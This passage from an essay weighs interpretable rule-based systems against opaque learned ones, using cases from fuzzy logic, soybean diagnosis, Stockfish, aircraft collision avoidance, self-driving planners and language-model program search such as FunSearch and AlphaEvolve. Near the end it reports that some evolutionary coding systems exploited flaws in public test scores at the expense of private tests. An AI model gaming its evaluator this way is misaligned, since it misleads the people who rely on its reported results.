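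This argument counts against flat rule bases but not against readable systems in general, because Pathfinder's Bayesian network was large and its parts still had medical meanings.

His second argument is that the interpretability of learned fuzzy models is a "myth". *Does machine learning need fuzzy logic?* (Hüllermeier, 2015) gives the fullest version.

He first denies that rules are naturally easier to understand than formulas. Medical researchers care a great deal about interpretability, yet they almost never use rule models. They mostly use logistic regression, a formula with one coefficient per input. Each coefficient shows how strongly a factor such as smoking raises or lowers the probability of a disease.

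A model can be hard to understand even if each of its rules is clear, because an accurate model may need hundreds of rules, often with weights and a complicated method of combining their outputs. Hüllermeier and Lipton both make this complaint about large decision trees.

He also doubts that learned curves will match words. The curves depend on a random sample of data, and data rarely fall into the groups that people have names for. The ages in a population, for instance, do not form three clusters for "young", "middle-aged" and "old". Even if a program attaches words to its curves, the words may not help. Only a botanist knows what "petal length is medium" means for an iris, while anyone can understand "petal length is between 3.5 and 5.1".

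Hüllermeier attributes fuzzy systems' reputation for clarity to the hand-written ones, which were small and written by experts who already knew what the rules meant. When an algorithm writes the rules, the expert has to interpret rules they didn't write. He complains that authors almost never print a learned model and examine it, and instead report an interpretability score that looks more objective than it is. He concludes that learned fuzzy models "tend to be less rather than more interpretable" than other kinds.

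Hüllermeier relies on examples and his experience as a reviewer rather than an experiment in which people try to use different models. His comparison with logistic regression is still convincing, but it does not support pessimism about interpretable AI, because logistic regression is learned from data, readable and in routine use.

Many fuzzy researchers accept part of the criticism. Khaled and colleagues agree that Takagi-Sugeno systems built purely for performance are almost as opaque as black boxes, but argue that designers can prevent this by making interpretability a goal of training. Hüllermeier acknowledged useful work of this kind and did not deny that fuzzy logic could help build interpretable models. Constraints on the curves are a good response to his point about words, but they don't make hundreds of rules easier to understand, and they rely on the kind of score he distrusts.

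### Why training fails with many inputs

Using clustering to place rules keeps their number small, but the rules are still hard to train. In *Curse of Dimensionality for TSK Fuzzy Neural Networks*, Cui, Wu and Xu (2021) traced the difficulty to the third layer, which divides each rule's firing strength by the total across all rules.

With Gaussian curves, a rule's strength is e^(−d), where d is the sum of one squared distance per input. Suppose three rules have d = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. Their shares of the total strength are 40%, 27% and 33%, so all three contribute. Adding inputs adds terms to each sum. If the sums grow a hundredfold, to 10, 50 and 30, the first rule gets almost 100% and the second gets about 4 parts in a billion billion. Each example then activates very few rules, often just one. The adjustments to the curves also become large and erratic, and the trained system does worse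 on new data.

Cui and colleagues tested two fixes. Their own, HTSK, divides each sum by the number of inputs, so the sums no longer grow as inputs are added. The other, LogTSK, came from earlier work and bases the shares on 1/d. With LogTSK, the three rules get 65%, 13% and 22%, and multiplying every d by a hundred doesn't change these shares.

Both repairs raised accuracy. On 14 datasets with between 10 and 4,955 inputs, systems with 30 rules averaged 84.7% without a repair, 87.5% with LogTSK and 87.8% with HTSK. Starting with curves five times as wide alone averaged 86.8%, about two-thirds of HTSK's improvement. On images of handwritten digits, where each of the 784 pixels is an input, HTSK raised accuracy from 95.6% to 98.2%. The repaired systems remained more accurate when the researchers changed the number of rules.

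These results count against Hüllermeier's claim that the number of rules must explode, since 30 were enough for 784 inputs. But they support his claim about interpretability. Each rule has its own curve for every pixel, so the digit system has 30 × 784 = 23,520 curves. HTSK is also mathematically the same as widening every curve by a factor of 28, the square root of the number of inputs. If a curve starts with a width of one standard deviation, a pixel value three standard deviations from its centre belongs to degree 0.01 before the widening and 0.99 after it, so the widened curve barely distinguishes one pixel value from another.

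One could also say that the curves keep their widths but the word "and" changes its meaning, so that a rule applies to the extent that its conditions hold on average. One complete mismatch among 784 conditions then hardly matters. On either reading, the rule does not do what its text suggests. In Cui and colleagues' tests on random data with many inputs, nearly every rule was active for every example, so a person could no longer explain an answer by pointing to one or two rules.

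Fuzzy systems can handle many inputs in other ways. Some programs drop the less important conditions from each rule, which also makes the rules shorter and easier to read. Compressing the inputs beforehand by a standard statistical method did worst in Cui and colleagues' comparison, at 82.2%. Deep fuzzy systems, such as one program for predicting driver fatigue, put an ordinary neural network in front of the rules, so the rules apply to quantities that the network has computed. A rule that begins "if feature 12 is high" is readable only to someone who knows what feature 12 is, so most of the opacity has moved into the network.

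### Recent results

Neuro-fuzzy systems still do well on small problems, and giving up some readability still improves their accuracy. *Interpretable Fuzzy Inference for UAV Target Tracking Using Bounding-Box Geometry* (2026) compares two controllers for a drone that follows a target. Both take three inputs and use the same conditions in their rules. The Mamdani version gives its outputs as fuzzy sets, while the Takagi-Sugeno version uses formulas fitted by least squares. The formulas reduced the error markedly, especially for large turning angles. The difference is a fairly clean measure of the accuracy lost by expressing a rule's output in words, although fitting the formulas to data may account for part of the gain.

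The best fuzzy systems come close to the leading opaque methods on standard classification tasks with tables of data, but do not beat them. *A Class Inference Scheme With Dempster-Shafer Theory for Learning Fuzzy-Classifier Systems* (2025) tests a program that learns fuzzy rules with everyday terms and combines their votes as evidence. The program had the third-best average rank, behind random forest and XGBoost, which each combine the answers of many decision trees. Both ran with default settings, so tuning might have increased their lead.

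Keeping the words completely fixed costs more. *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (2025) describes a program that builds a tree of fuzzy rules from curves it sets in advance and never adjusts. The paper compares it with other readable methods on ten datasets:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fuzzy tree with fixed curves | 76.9% |
| RIPPER (ordinary if-then rules) | 76.9% |
| Fuzzy rules trained by gradient descent | 81.1% |
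| CART (ordinary decision tree) | 81.8% |
| C4.5 (ordinary decision tree) | 83.6% |

The fuzzy tree is about four points behind the fuzzy rules trained by gradient descent. Its fixed curves probably explain some of that gap, but the tree is also built in a single quick pass through the data, while the rules are trained over repeated passes on a graphics processor. CART and C4.5, which date from the 1980s and 1990s, beat both fuzzy methods on average. They place a sharp cut-off wherever it best separates the data, and a question such as "is petal length over 4.9?" keeps its meaning wherever the cut-off lands. However, their trees can have hundreds of branches.

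## Hand-written systems against learned ones

When algorithms replaced engineers in writing fuzzy rules, the rules often became harder to read. Because both changes happened together, it is hard to tell which one mattered. A better test keeps the task fixed and swaps one component. Researchers have made such comparisons for soybean diseases, chess, aircraft and cars, though some isolate the change better than others.

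### Soybean diseases

In the 1970s, researchers at the University of Illinois worked on an expert system for diagnosing soybean diseases and produced two sets of rules for it. They wrote one set from plant pathologists' explanations of how they reached a diagnosis. They got the other by giving a few hundred diagnosed cases to AQ, a learning program by Ryszard Michalski. AQ starts with a description of one case of a disease and broadens it to cover other cases of that disease, but not cases of any other. If a single description can't cover them all, AQ joins several with "or".

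Michalski and R. L. Chilausky published the comparison in 1980. Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, give results for 340 cases and 17 diseases:

| | Experts' rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among those offered | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
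| Average number of diagnoses offered | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The experts' rules nearly always put the right disease on the list, but they often ranked another one above it. Michalski and colleagues give the example of a plant with mildew on the upper surface of its leaves in August. The experts' rules give essential signs 80% of the weight and confirming signs 20%. The plant has every essential sign of powdery mildew and one of the two confirming signs, so its score for that disease is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Downy mildew grows on the lower surface, but the plant has the other six of its seven essential signs and half of the confirming ones. Its score for downy mildew is therefore 0.8 × 6/7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.79, close enough for the program to offer both diseases. AQ may have separated such diseases better because it built each description by contrast with the others, whereas the pathologists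 described what each disease looks like.

The learned rules were still if-then rules about leaves, seeds and weather, though some were odd. AQ's rule for purple seed stain accepts either of two descriptions. One has eight conditions, including purple seeds and normal plant height. The other requires only normal leaves, abnormal seeds and normal seed size, and leaves out the colour purple. A grower could apply this rule easily but would not learn much about the disease from it.

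At least one expert preferred the learned rules anyway. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, describes an earlier round of the experiment with the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen. Jacobsen's rules diagnosed 83% of 376 new cases correctly, and 93% after much more work. The learned rules got one case wrong. Jacobsen then adopted the learned rules as reference material in place of his own.

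The exact size of the gap is less certain. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992) reports that Marion Edwards could not reproduce the published results for the experts' rules using the public copy of the data, and suspected that this copy differed from the original. For one leaf disease, the experts' rule required normal or heavier rain, while the learned rule required normal or lighter rain. The public data fitted the learned rule, but a second set of cases from Michalski fitted the experts' rule. Some of AQ's lead of 26 percentage points may therefore have come from matching peculiarities of one set of cases, though probably not all of it.

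This comparison changed who or what wrote the rules but kept them about equally readable. People still contributed to both sets, because they had chosen the 41 features that the rules could use. Michie thought that experts were good at choosing what to measure, but tests at his Edinburgh laboratory showed that they could put less of their skill into words as the task became more complex. Experts teach apprentices mainly through well-chosen examples, and Michie wanted to teach programs the same way.

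*An Overview of Some Recent Machine Learning Research and Applications* (Metfessel and O'Rorke, 1990) reports that at least 300 large corporations had bought Expert-Ease, a program for personal computers that learned decision trees and cost about $2,000. It also describes a test on credit card applications in which a learned decision tree was right about 80% of the time, no better than the existing method. An improved algorithm that cut back branches reached about 85%. The shorter trees were easier to read and more accurate, the opposite of what a trade-off between readability and accuracy would predict.

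### Chess

Stockfish, a free chess program that plays better than any human, has two main parts. The search tries moves, replies to those moves, replies to the replies and so on. The evaluation scores the position at the end of each sequence. The search then works backward from these scores, assuming that each player picks the best move available, and skips any sequence that cannot change the result.

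Until August 2020, Stockfish's evaluation was a hand-written formula based on chess concepts such as king safety. The developers then added a neural network as an alternative. The network had learned from millions of positions, each scored by a search of moderate depth, so it could estimate the result of such a search in one step. Only part of its calculation changes after a typical move, which makes it fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

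The developers kept the search the same and compared the two evaluations directly. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* gives the results in Elo points, the standard scale of playing strength, on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%. In 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, which gave it 63% of the points and a lead of 93 Elo. With more time and processing power, the lead was 89 Elo.

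The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates whole releases at three speeds of play. Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, also included other changes.

| Time per game | Stockfish 11 | Stockfish 12 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3158 | 3326 | 168 |
| Long | 3383 | 3488 | 105 |
| Very long | 3440 | 3530 | 90 |

The gain shrinks as the program gets more time. A deeper search can probably make up for some of a weaker evaluation's mistakes, but strong programs also draw more of their slow games, which narrows the rating gaps between them.

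The developers stopped improving the hand-written formula but kept it in the program in case it could still help the network, which it hardly did. By 2023 Stockfish used it only for positions that one side had nearly won, where its speed mattered more than its accuracy. The developers removed it that August. Stockfish lost about 2 Elo, according to the note on the change reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, and its code shrank by about a quarter. The old evaluation was by then about 250 Elo weaker than the network, according to Stockfish's documentation as quoted in a forum post, *SF wiki exploration*. That gap gives the network an expected score of 81%, but the comparison is between a formula that nobody had worked on for three years and a network that developers had kept improving.

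Replacing the old formula with a network changed both how much of the system people had written and how easily they could read it. A strong player could read the formula term by term, whereas the network is opaque. The swap supports the pessimists more than it first appears to, because the formula was not purely hand-written. Its developers had spent years tuning its values with huge numbers of test games, so those values already depended heavily on data. People had still chosen its concepts, and the formula, limited to those concepts, lost badly to a network without that limit.

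But the search stayed hand-written. The release notes for Stockfish 18, from January 2026, describe a "heavily refined search" that corrects evaluations using patterns found earlier in the same search. Some human chess knowledge has also come back as inputs to the network. Stockfish 18 added information about which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 added information about pairs of pawns. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 Elo in total from these inputs and other changes. Programmers can still read the search and name the inputs, but they can't read how the network turns those inputs into an evaluation.

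### Aircraft collision avoidance

Large passenger aircraft must carry a system that warns pilots in the last minute before a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), in wide use since the mid-1990s, does this with hand-written rules. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, outline its main steps:

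1. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines to estimate how soon and how closely the aircraft will pass.
2. If both numbers are small, it works out what a standard climb and a standard descent would achieve, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to react. It chooses the direction that leaves more space.
3. It then picks the gentlest climb or descent that leaves enough space.

Many more rules deal with noisy sensors, unexpected behaviour by pilots and encounters with several aircraft. Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory helped develop these rules over decades. According to the laboratory's 2010 report, *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, TCAS contained rules "whose justification has been lost", much like those in MYCIN. TCAS also became hard to modify, as XCON had. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) says that any change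 to the rules can affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict.

In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS told one pilot to climb and the other to descend. The first pilot descended instead, as an air traffic controller had instructed. TCAS could have prevented the collision by telling the second pilot to climb, but its rules did not allow this reversal. Engineers later changed the rules to cover that situation.

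The successor to TCAS, ACAS X, replaces most of these rules with a table of numbers. Its designers assign probabilities to the ways aircraft and pilots might behave, and set a large penalty for a near-collision and a small one for an alert. An optimisation program then works backward from the moment of possible collision to find the action with the lowest expected penalty in each of up to 10 million situations.

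Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 1. If staying silent leaves a 1-in-1,000 chance of collision, the expected penalty is 10. If telling the pilot to climb cuts that chance to 2 in 10,000, the expected penalty is 2 for the remaining risk plus 1 for the alert, or 3 in total, so the table selects "climb". If both chances are 20 times smaller, the expected penalty is 0.5 for silence and 1.1 for the alert, so the system stays silent. TCAS has no common scale for weighing safety against unnecessary alerts.

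The optimisation takes about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produces a table of about 300 megabytes, which would not have been feasible when engineers designed TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that, in simulations based on recorded radar data, the new approach significantly improved safety and operational performance. They helped to develop ACAS X, so they are not neutral.

Airliners are now involved in only about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, so real accidents are too rare to compare TCAS with ACAS X. TCAS is partly responsible for that low rate, but it gives many unnecessary alerts in crowded airspace. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report*, prepared for European regulators, compared the systems using simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. That much real flying would produce about 46 collisions at the current rate. International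 authorities have since accepted ACAS X as a standard, although in 2025 airlines still had to carry TCAS.

People no longer write the rules for when to alert, but they still choose the costs and design the model of how aircraft move. Anyone can look up a single entry in the table. In a simplified version, for example, an aircraft that is climbing 200 feet below another, 20 seconds before a possible collision, should descend. But nobody could read 10 million entries, so the table has little simulatability. The designers' priorities are easier to read than they were in TCAS, because they are now set out in a short list of costs instead of being scattered across rules that nobody could fully explain.

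### Driving

In 2023 a mostly rule-based program beat many learned systems to win a competition for self-driving software. The competition used nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real traffic, and included closed-loop and forecasting tests. In closed-loop tests, the program steers the simulated car, and its choices affect the situations it faces next. In forecasting tests, the program predicts where the recorded driver went.

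The core of the winner was a planner called PDM-Closed, which *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes. The planner assumes that everyone else on the road will keep the same speed and direction for the next four seconds. It then uses a standard formula for following traffic to generate 15 possible paths, each with a different target speed, and scores them on traffic rules, progress and comfort. The car follows the path with the best score. The Sendai subway controller chose its brake settings in much the same way in 1987.

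Accounts differ on whether the winner was entirely rule-based. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* names the rule-based PDM-Closed, but the winning team's paper, *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), names PDM-Hybrid, which adds a learned component. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) explains that this component adjusts only the later part of the planned path, so it has little influence on how the car drives in the closed-loop tests. The rules determined nearly all of the car's driving, and the learned component mainly helped with forecasting.

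The planners in this comparison differed in both authorship and readability, and the readable, hand-written one won. But the simulator may have helped it. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, and lane changes in nuPlan often led to collisions and heavy penalties. Objects could also appear suddenly in front of the car if a planner drove faster than the recorded driver had, which favored cautious driving. The winning team also acknowledged that researchers had shown learned planners working on real roads, but that real-world driving remained a serious challenge for rule-based ones.

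Three years later, in May 2026, *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* combined the planner with a network trained by trial and error in simulation. The rules control the car unless every one of the 15 paths would hit something, leave the road or make no progress, in which case the network takes over. The network drives more assertively, but its simple training goals left out comfort and keeping to the lane, and it tends to adapt too closely to the other drivers it met in training. The readable rules therefore handle routine driving, while the opaque network controls the car in the hardest moments, when an explanation would be most useful.

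### Sutton's bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, compared methods built on human knowledge with methods that rely on computation. Based on contests between the two, he argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that exploit computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin".

The argument is that researchers keep building human knowledge into their programs because it helps at first, even though this approach later falls behind. The amount of computation available hardly changes during a typical research project, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But computation keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten. A program that searches or learns can use the extra computation, while a fixed set of hand-written rules gains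 little from it. Hand-built knowledge can also complicate a program in ways that make general methods harder to apply.

One of Sutton's examples is chess. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* recounts how brute-force search on special hardware beat programs that relied on chess knowledge. Anyone can follow a line of moves from a search and see why the program rejected it, so the example shows that Sutton is arguing against human authorship rather than readable systems. His argument also favours AQ's soybean rules, which an algorithm found in data, and the optimised table of ACAS X. It counts against Cyc because people wrote its assertions, and would do so even if nobody could read them.

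Sutton does come closer to the pessimists' view in one part of the essay, where he writes that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. If he is right, a successful learned system will probably be complicated. Like Shane Legg's result on prediction, his claim counts against simulatability, but not against the possibility that the system's parts have clear meanings.

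The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in a post called *A Better Lesson*. He argued that learned systems still rely on human ingenuity, but in different places. Image-recognition networks work well partly because people designed them to detect an object wherever it appears in the picture, and people also collect and label the training examples. He added that Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, was slowing down, and that enormous amounts of computation have costs. Developers have since bought far more computation, which goes against Brooks's argument about its limits. His point about human design has held up better. Stockfish's programmers still write its search, and the designers of ACAS X still write the model behind its table.

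Sutton's lesson also depends on a program having data to learn from. Chess programs can generate as many positions as they need, but nobody can collect millions of real mid-air collisions, so engineers have to build a model of how aircraft behave. XCON also lacked data on computers that no customer had ordered yet.

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models use massive computation but also absorb a great deal of human knowledge from their training text, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. On this view, an opaque model can fall behind because it relies on human knowledge, just as an expert system can.

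### Authorship or readability

The chess result supports the first premise of the pessimistic argument, that interpretable systems lost to opaque ones. The two kinds of system competed directly in chess, whereas commercial expert systems lost mainly to ordinary software. Aircraft collision avoidance supports the premise only weakly, because the entries in the new table still have meanings. The driving competition is evidence against it.

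The second premise, that the older systems lost because they were interpretable, has much less support. In the soybean experiment, which comes closest to isolating the effect of who writes the rules, performance improved greatly when an algorithm wrote them, and people could still read them. TCAS became hard to improve because of two problems with writing rules by hand at scale: the rules interacted in ways that weren't visible in any single rule, and nobody had recorded the reasons for some of them.

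Chess is the only case in which a carefully tuned, readable formula lost by a wide margin to an opaque network while the rest of the program stayed the same. But people had chosen the concepts in that formula. To measure the effect of readability alone, an algorithm would have to learn a readable evaluation, including its concepts, from the same millions of positions as the network.

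## Rules and programs written by language models

Stockfish's readable evaluation could use only concepts that people had thought of. A language model can propose concepts of its own and write them as ordinary code. It can also turn manuals and textbooks into rules, a job that used to take engineers and specialists years. If the labour of writing rules held expert systems back, readable systems should now be able to compete with opaque ones.

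### How FunSearch finds programs

An early test of this idea was FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied it to several problems, including bin packing. In bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each one into a bin immediately, using as few bins as possible overall. The search works like this:

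1. People write an evaluator, which packs sets of sample items and scores a program by how few bins it needs. They also write the fixed part of the program, which puts each item into the bin with the highest priority. The search changes only the function that calculates the priorities. It starts from "best fit", a standard method that picks the fullest bin with enough room.
2. FunSearch selects two earlier versions of the function, favouring high-scoring and short ones, and shows them to a language model in order of quality. The model writes a new version.
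3. The evaluator runs the new version. FunSearch discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer, and otherwise stores it with its score.
4. The cycle repeats about a million times. Several groups of programs develop separately, so that the search does not settle too early on one idea. Every four hours, FunSearch deletes the worse half of the groups and restarts them from the best programs in the others.

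FunSearch can work even if the language model's suggestions are often wrong, because the evaluator filters out the bad ones. On four standard bin-packing benchmarks, best fit used 4.9–6.1% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's program used 2.5–5.3% more. On a different mix of 100,000 items, the excess was 3.79% for best fit and 0.03% for FunSearch's program.

### How readable the programs are

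Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, examined FunSearch's programs line by line. The easiest to read, called c12, is for bins that hold 150 units and items of 20 to 100 units. It sets a bin's priority by how much space would remain after adding the item:

| Space remaining | Priority |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 1 |
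| 8–9 | 0.9 |
| 10–12 | 0.95 |
| 13–15 | 0.97 |
| 16–21 | 0.98 |
| More than 21 | 0.99 |

These rules are easy to follow, but their purpose is harder to work out. An empty bin is always available and always has a priority of 0.99, so the program never chooses a bin where 8 to 21 units would remain. The different priorities it gives those bins, from 0.9 to 0.98, therefore have no effect, and 10 of the program's 25 lines are unnecessary. The program simply uses a bin if the item almost fills it, and otherwise uses the first bin that would have more than 21 units left.

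Suppose an item of 50 units arrives when one bin has 75 units free and another has 64. Best fit puts the item in the second bin and leaves 14 units, where no later item can fit because the smallest item is 20 units. The FunSearch program puts it in the first bin and leaves 25 units, where a small item could still fit. This strategy beats best fit by about 2% on average with 500 items, but it does worse with fewer than 90, probably because too few items arrive to fill the gaps.

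The best program for the other mix of items, c14, is only a few lines long but much harder to understand. One line takes each bin's priority and subtracts the priority of the previous bin in the list, for no apparent reason. Herrmann and Pallez had to run several sets of experiments to find out what the program was doing. They call FunSearch's heuristics "largely opaque even to domain experts". They then designed a simpler method with two adjustable numbers, which they report is more efficient and works for more kinds of items. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) also found that most bin-packing programs written by language models did well on the kind of items used to develop them but not on others.

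Reading the code was more useful in another of FunSearch's problems. A cap set is a collection of points in a grid, with three positions along each dimension, in which no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points; the previous record was 496. In a related problem with 12 coordinates, Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that the program treated the coordinates as four groups of three, a pattern that would probably have been harder to see in a bare list of points. They then restricted FunSearch to solutions with this symmetry, which made the search much smaller. The new solutions raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension from 2.2184 to 2.2202.

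### AlphaEvolve and its successors

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a successor that can revise whole codebases instead of a single function. A fast language model supplies many ideas and a stronger one supplies fewer, better ones. One program the system produced helps schedule work in Google's data centres and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google DeepMind lists the program's readable code as an advantage because engineers can debug it and predict what it will do.

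Writing such programs now takes very little time or money. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system took two days to find better rules for what a computer keeps in its fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single script that broke ten records for fitting circles into a space, at a cost of $28. In most of these systems, the language model writes each candidate program in one go. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) instead uses an agent that runs its own experiments before submitting a program for scoring.

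Some of the progress comes from adjusting numbers. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 runs of four such systems and found that changing numerical settings was the most common kind of edit. In the mathematical tasks, the best programs were typically a third longer than the starting program and contained 70% more numbers. The researchers also took 15 programs from partway through runs and tuned only their numbers by a standard method, which matched or beat the final result of the whole run in 13 cases. A reader can see each number but not why it has that value, which was also a problem with the older rules in TCAS.

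Many of AlphaEvolve's successes also improve neural networks instead of replacing them. For example, one neural network found workable solutions to 14% of electricity-grid problems before AlphaEvolve improved it and over 88% afterward. People can read the code that AlphaEvolve changed, but the network is still opaque.

### Language models that write the rules of a game

A more direct test compares a rule base written by a language model with one written by people. Researchers have done this with games, whose rules can be written as code. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) calls this "code as world model" and stresses that the language model writes the program, which then runs without the model.

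In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of ten games and records of five matches in each. Four of the games were new, so the model could not have seen them in training. The model wrote code for the legal moves, the effect of each move and the scoring. Automatic tests compared the code's predictions with the recorded matches, and the model corrected the code until the tests passed or the budget ran out. A conventional search program then used the code to look ahead and choose moves.

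In the five games without hidden information, the drafted code played about as well as hand-written code with the same search. It also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly in all five. With hidden information, it beat or matched Gemini in four of the other five games. In those games, the code also had to work out what the hidden cards or values might be. Its error rates on new matches were:

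| Game | Errors in applying the rules | Errors in inferring hidden information | Calls to the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadranto (new) | 0% | 1.4% | 6 |
| Leduc poker | 0.2% | 0% | 4 |
| Bargaining | 1.7% | 0% | 23 |
| Hand of war (new) | 1.9% | 6.4% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 25% | 46% | 500 |

Gin rummy's scoring is complicated and has several stages, and 500 attempts were not enough to get it right. (The paper's text gives a slightly lower error rate, 21%, for applying the rules.) The code still did well against Gemini, but mainly because Gemini often forfeited by failing to make a valid move.

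Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, but code had the same advantage with the newer GPT-5.4 models. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) found that code written by these models won 29 games of Connect Four and lost 1 against the same kind of model playing directly. The paper's experiments cost about $2 in total.

Aguilar Martín also showed that drafted rules can pass a test and still be wrong. He left one tiebreak rule out of the description of a small board game. The rule decides 2.5% of games between players who move at random, but about half of games between good players. The language model's code lacked the rule, yet it passed a test on random games with 100% accuracy. A program built to play without the rule then scored 40.4% against an opponent with the full rules, where a fair match would give about 49.5%.

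The chance that N random games never trigger a rule this rare is 0.975ᴺ, or 88% for five games, 78% for ten and 8% for a hundred. More testing makes the error easier to catch, but it did not help the language model correct it. The model could translate rules into code, but it did not work out the missing rule even when given examples of it in action. Easier drafting therefore removes only part of the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, since somebody still has to know the rule and mention it.

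Language models do better at finding structure in some other kinds of data. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) had a language model write short formulas for how people make choices. On three tasks, the formulas predicted behaviour about as well as specialised models. The researchers needed a separate filter to reject formulas that fitted the data but made no psychological sense. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve in a similar way, but interpreted the simplest programs that fitted well rather than the most accurate ones, giving up some accuracy to get a program the researchers could learn from.

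### Inspecting, checking and understanding

People often confuse three properties that a program can have. People can *inspect* a program if they can read its parts. They can *check* it if they can reliably establish that its results are correct. They *understand* it if they know why it works and can tell when it would fail.

*CACHEFORGE* (2026), which describes programs for managing a computer's fast memory, treats the first property as a guarantee of the third. It calls a program's logic transparent "because it is written in code". FunSearch's c14 is a counterexample, because experts could read every line without knowing what it did.

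Nobody has to understand a program to check its result either. A computer can confirm that no three of the 512 points in the cap set lie on a line. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve revised a program that searches for limits on how fast computers can multiply large matrices. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers, so the researchers confirmed the final limit separately with exact fractions. OpenAI has since proved a stronger result.

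Mathematical proofs show most clearly the difference between checking a result and understanding it. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so mathematicians can trust a theorem without following the argument, as long as they confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's post *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), the Lean version was ready one day after the proof. It settled whether the conjecture was true, but did not show which ideas in the proof were new or where else they might be useful.

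A month earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had raised this concern in a declaration published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is only a "proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem almost always brought new insights. Mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the argument until students could learn it from a textbook. AI companies often announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new methods or connected them to earlier work.

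Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), on the website Proofs and Prompts. He points out that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the work of many people, fills thousands of pages, more than one person can fully absorb. He suggests that it may likewise take a "village of mathematicians" to understand an AI's proof. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks one person must be able to understand a whole proof. But on his account people still have to do the work of understanding after the proof exists, and the classification took decades.

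A correct answer is enough for packing bins, but not for a system that will face situations its testers did not foresee, as the missing tiebreak showed. The automatic test could not detect that the rule was absent, but someone who knew the game could have noticed by reading the code.

### Tasks without a cheap evaluator

*EvoMaestro* (2026) gives two conditions for this kind of search. The solution must be a runnable program, and a computer must be able to score it fairly reliably. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also say that the score should show small improvements, not just success or failure.

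Medical treatment does not meet the second condition. Eight specialists had to judge MYCIN's recommendations by hand, and they often disagreed. A search that needs a million evaluations could not rely on such a panel.

Designing automatic scoring can take a lot of work, even where it is possible. Google DeepMind set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. These experts didn't have to write the program, but they still had to specify exactly what they wanted from it, which is much of what made expert systems expensive.

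A search can also exploit flaws in the score. Pelleriti and colleagues compared results on the public tests that guided the search with results on private tests. Two of the four systems did well on the public tests at the expense of the private ones in at least 30% of the problems. One program improved on the public tests but lost 1,610 rating points on the private ones.

### Images and very long programs

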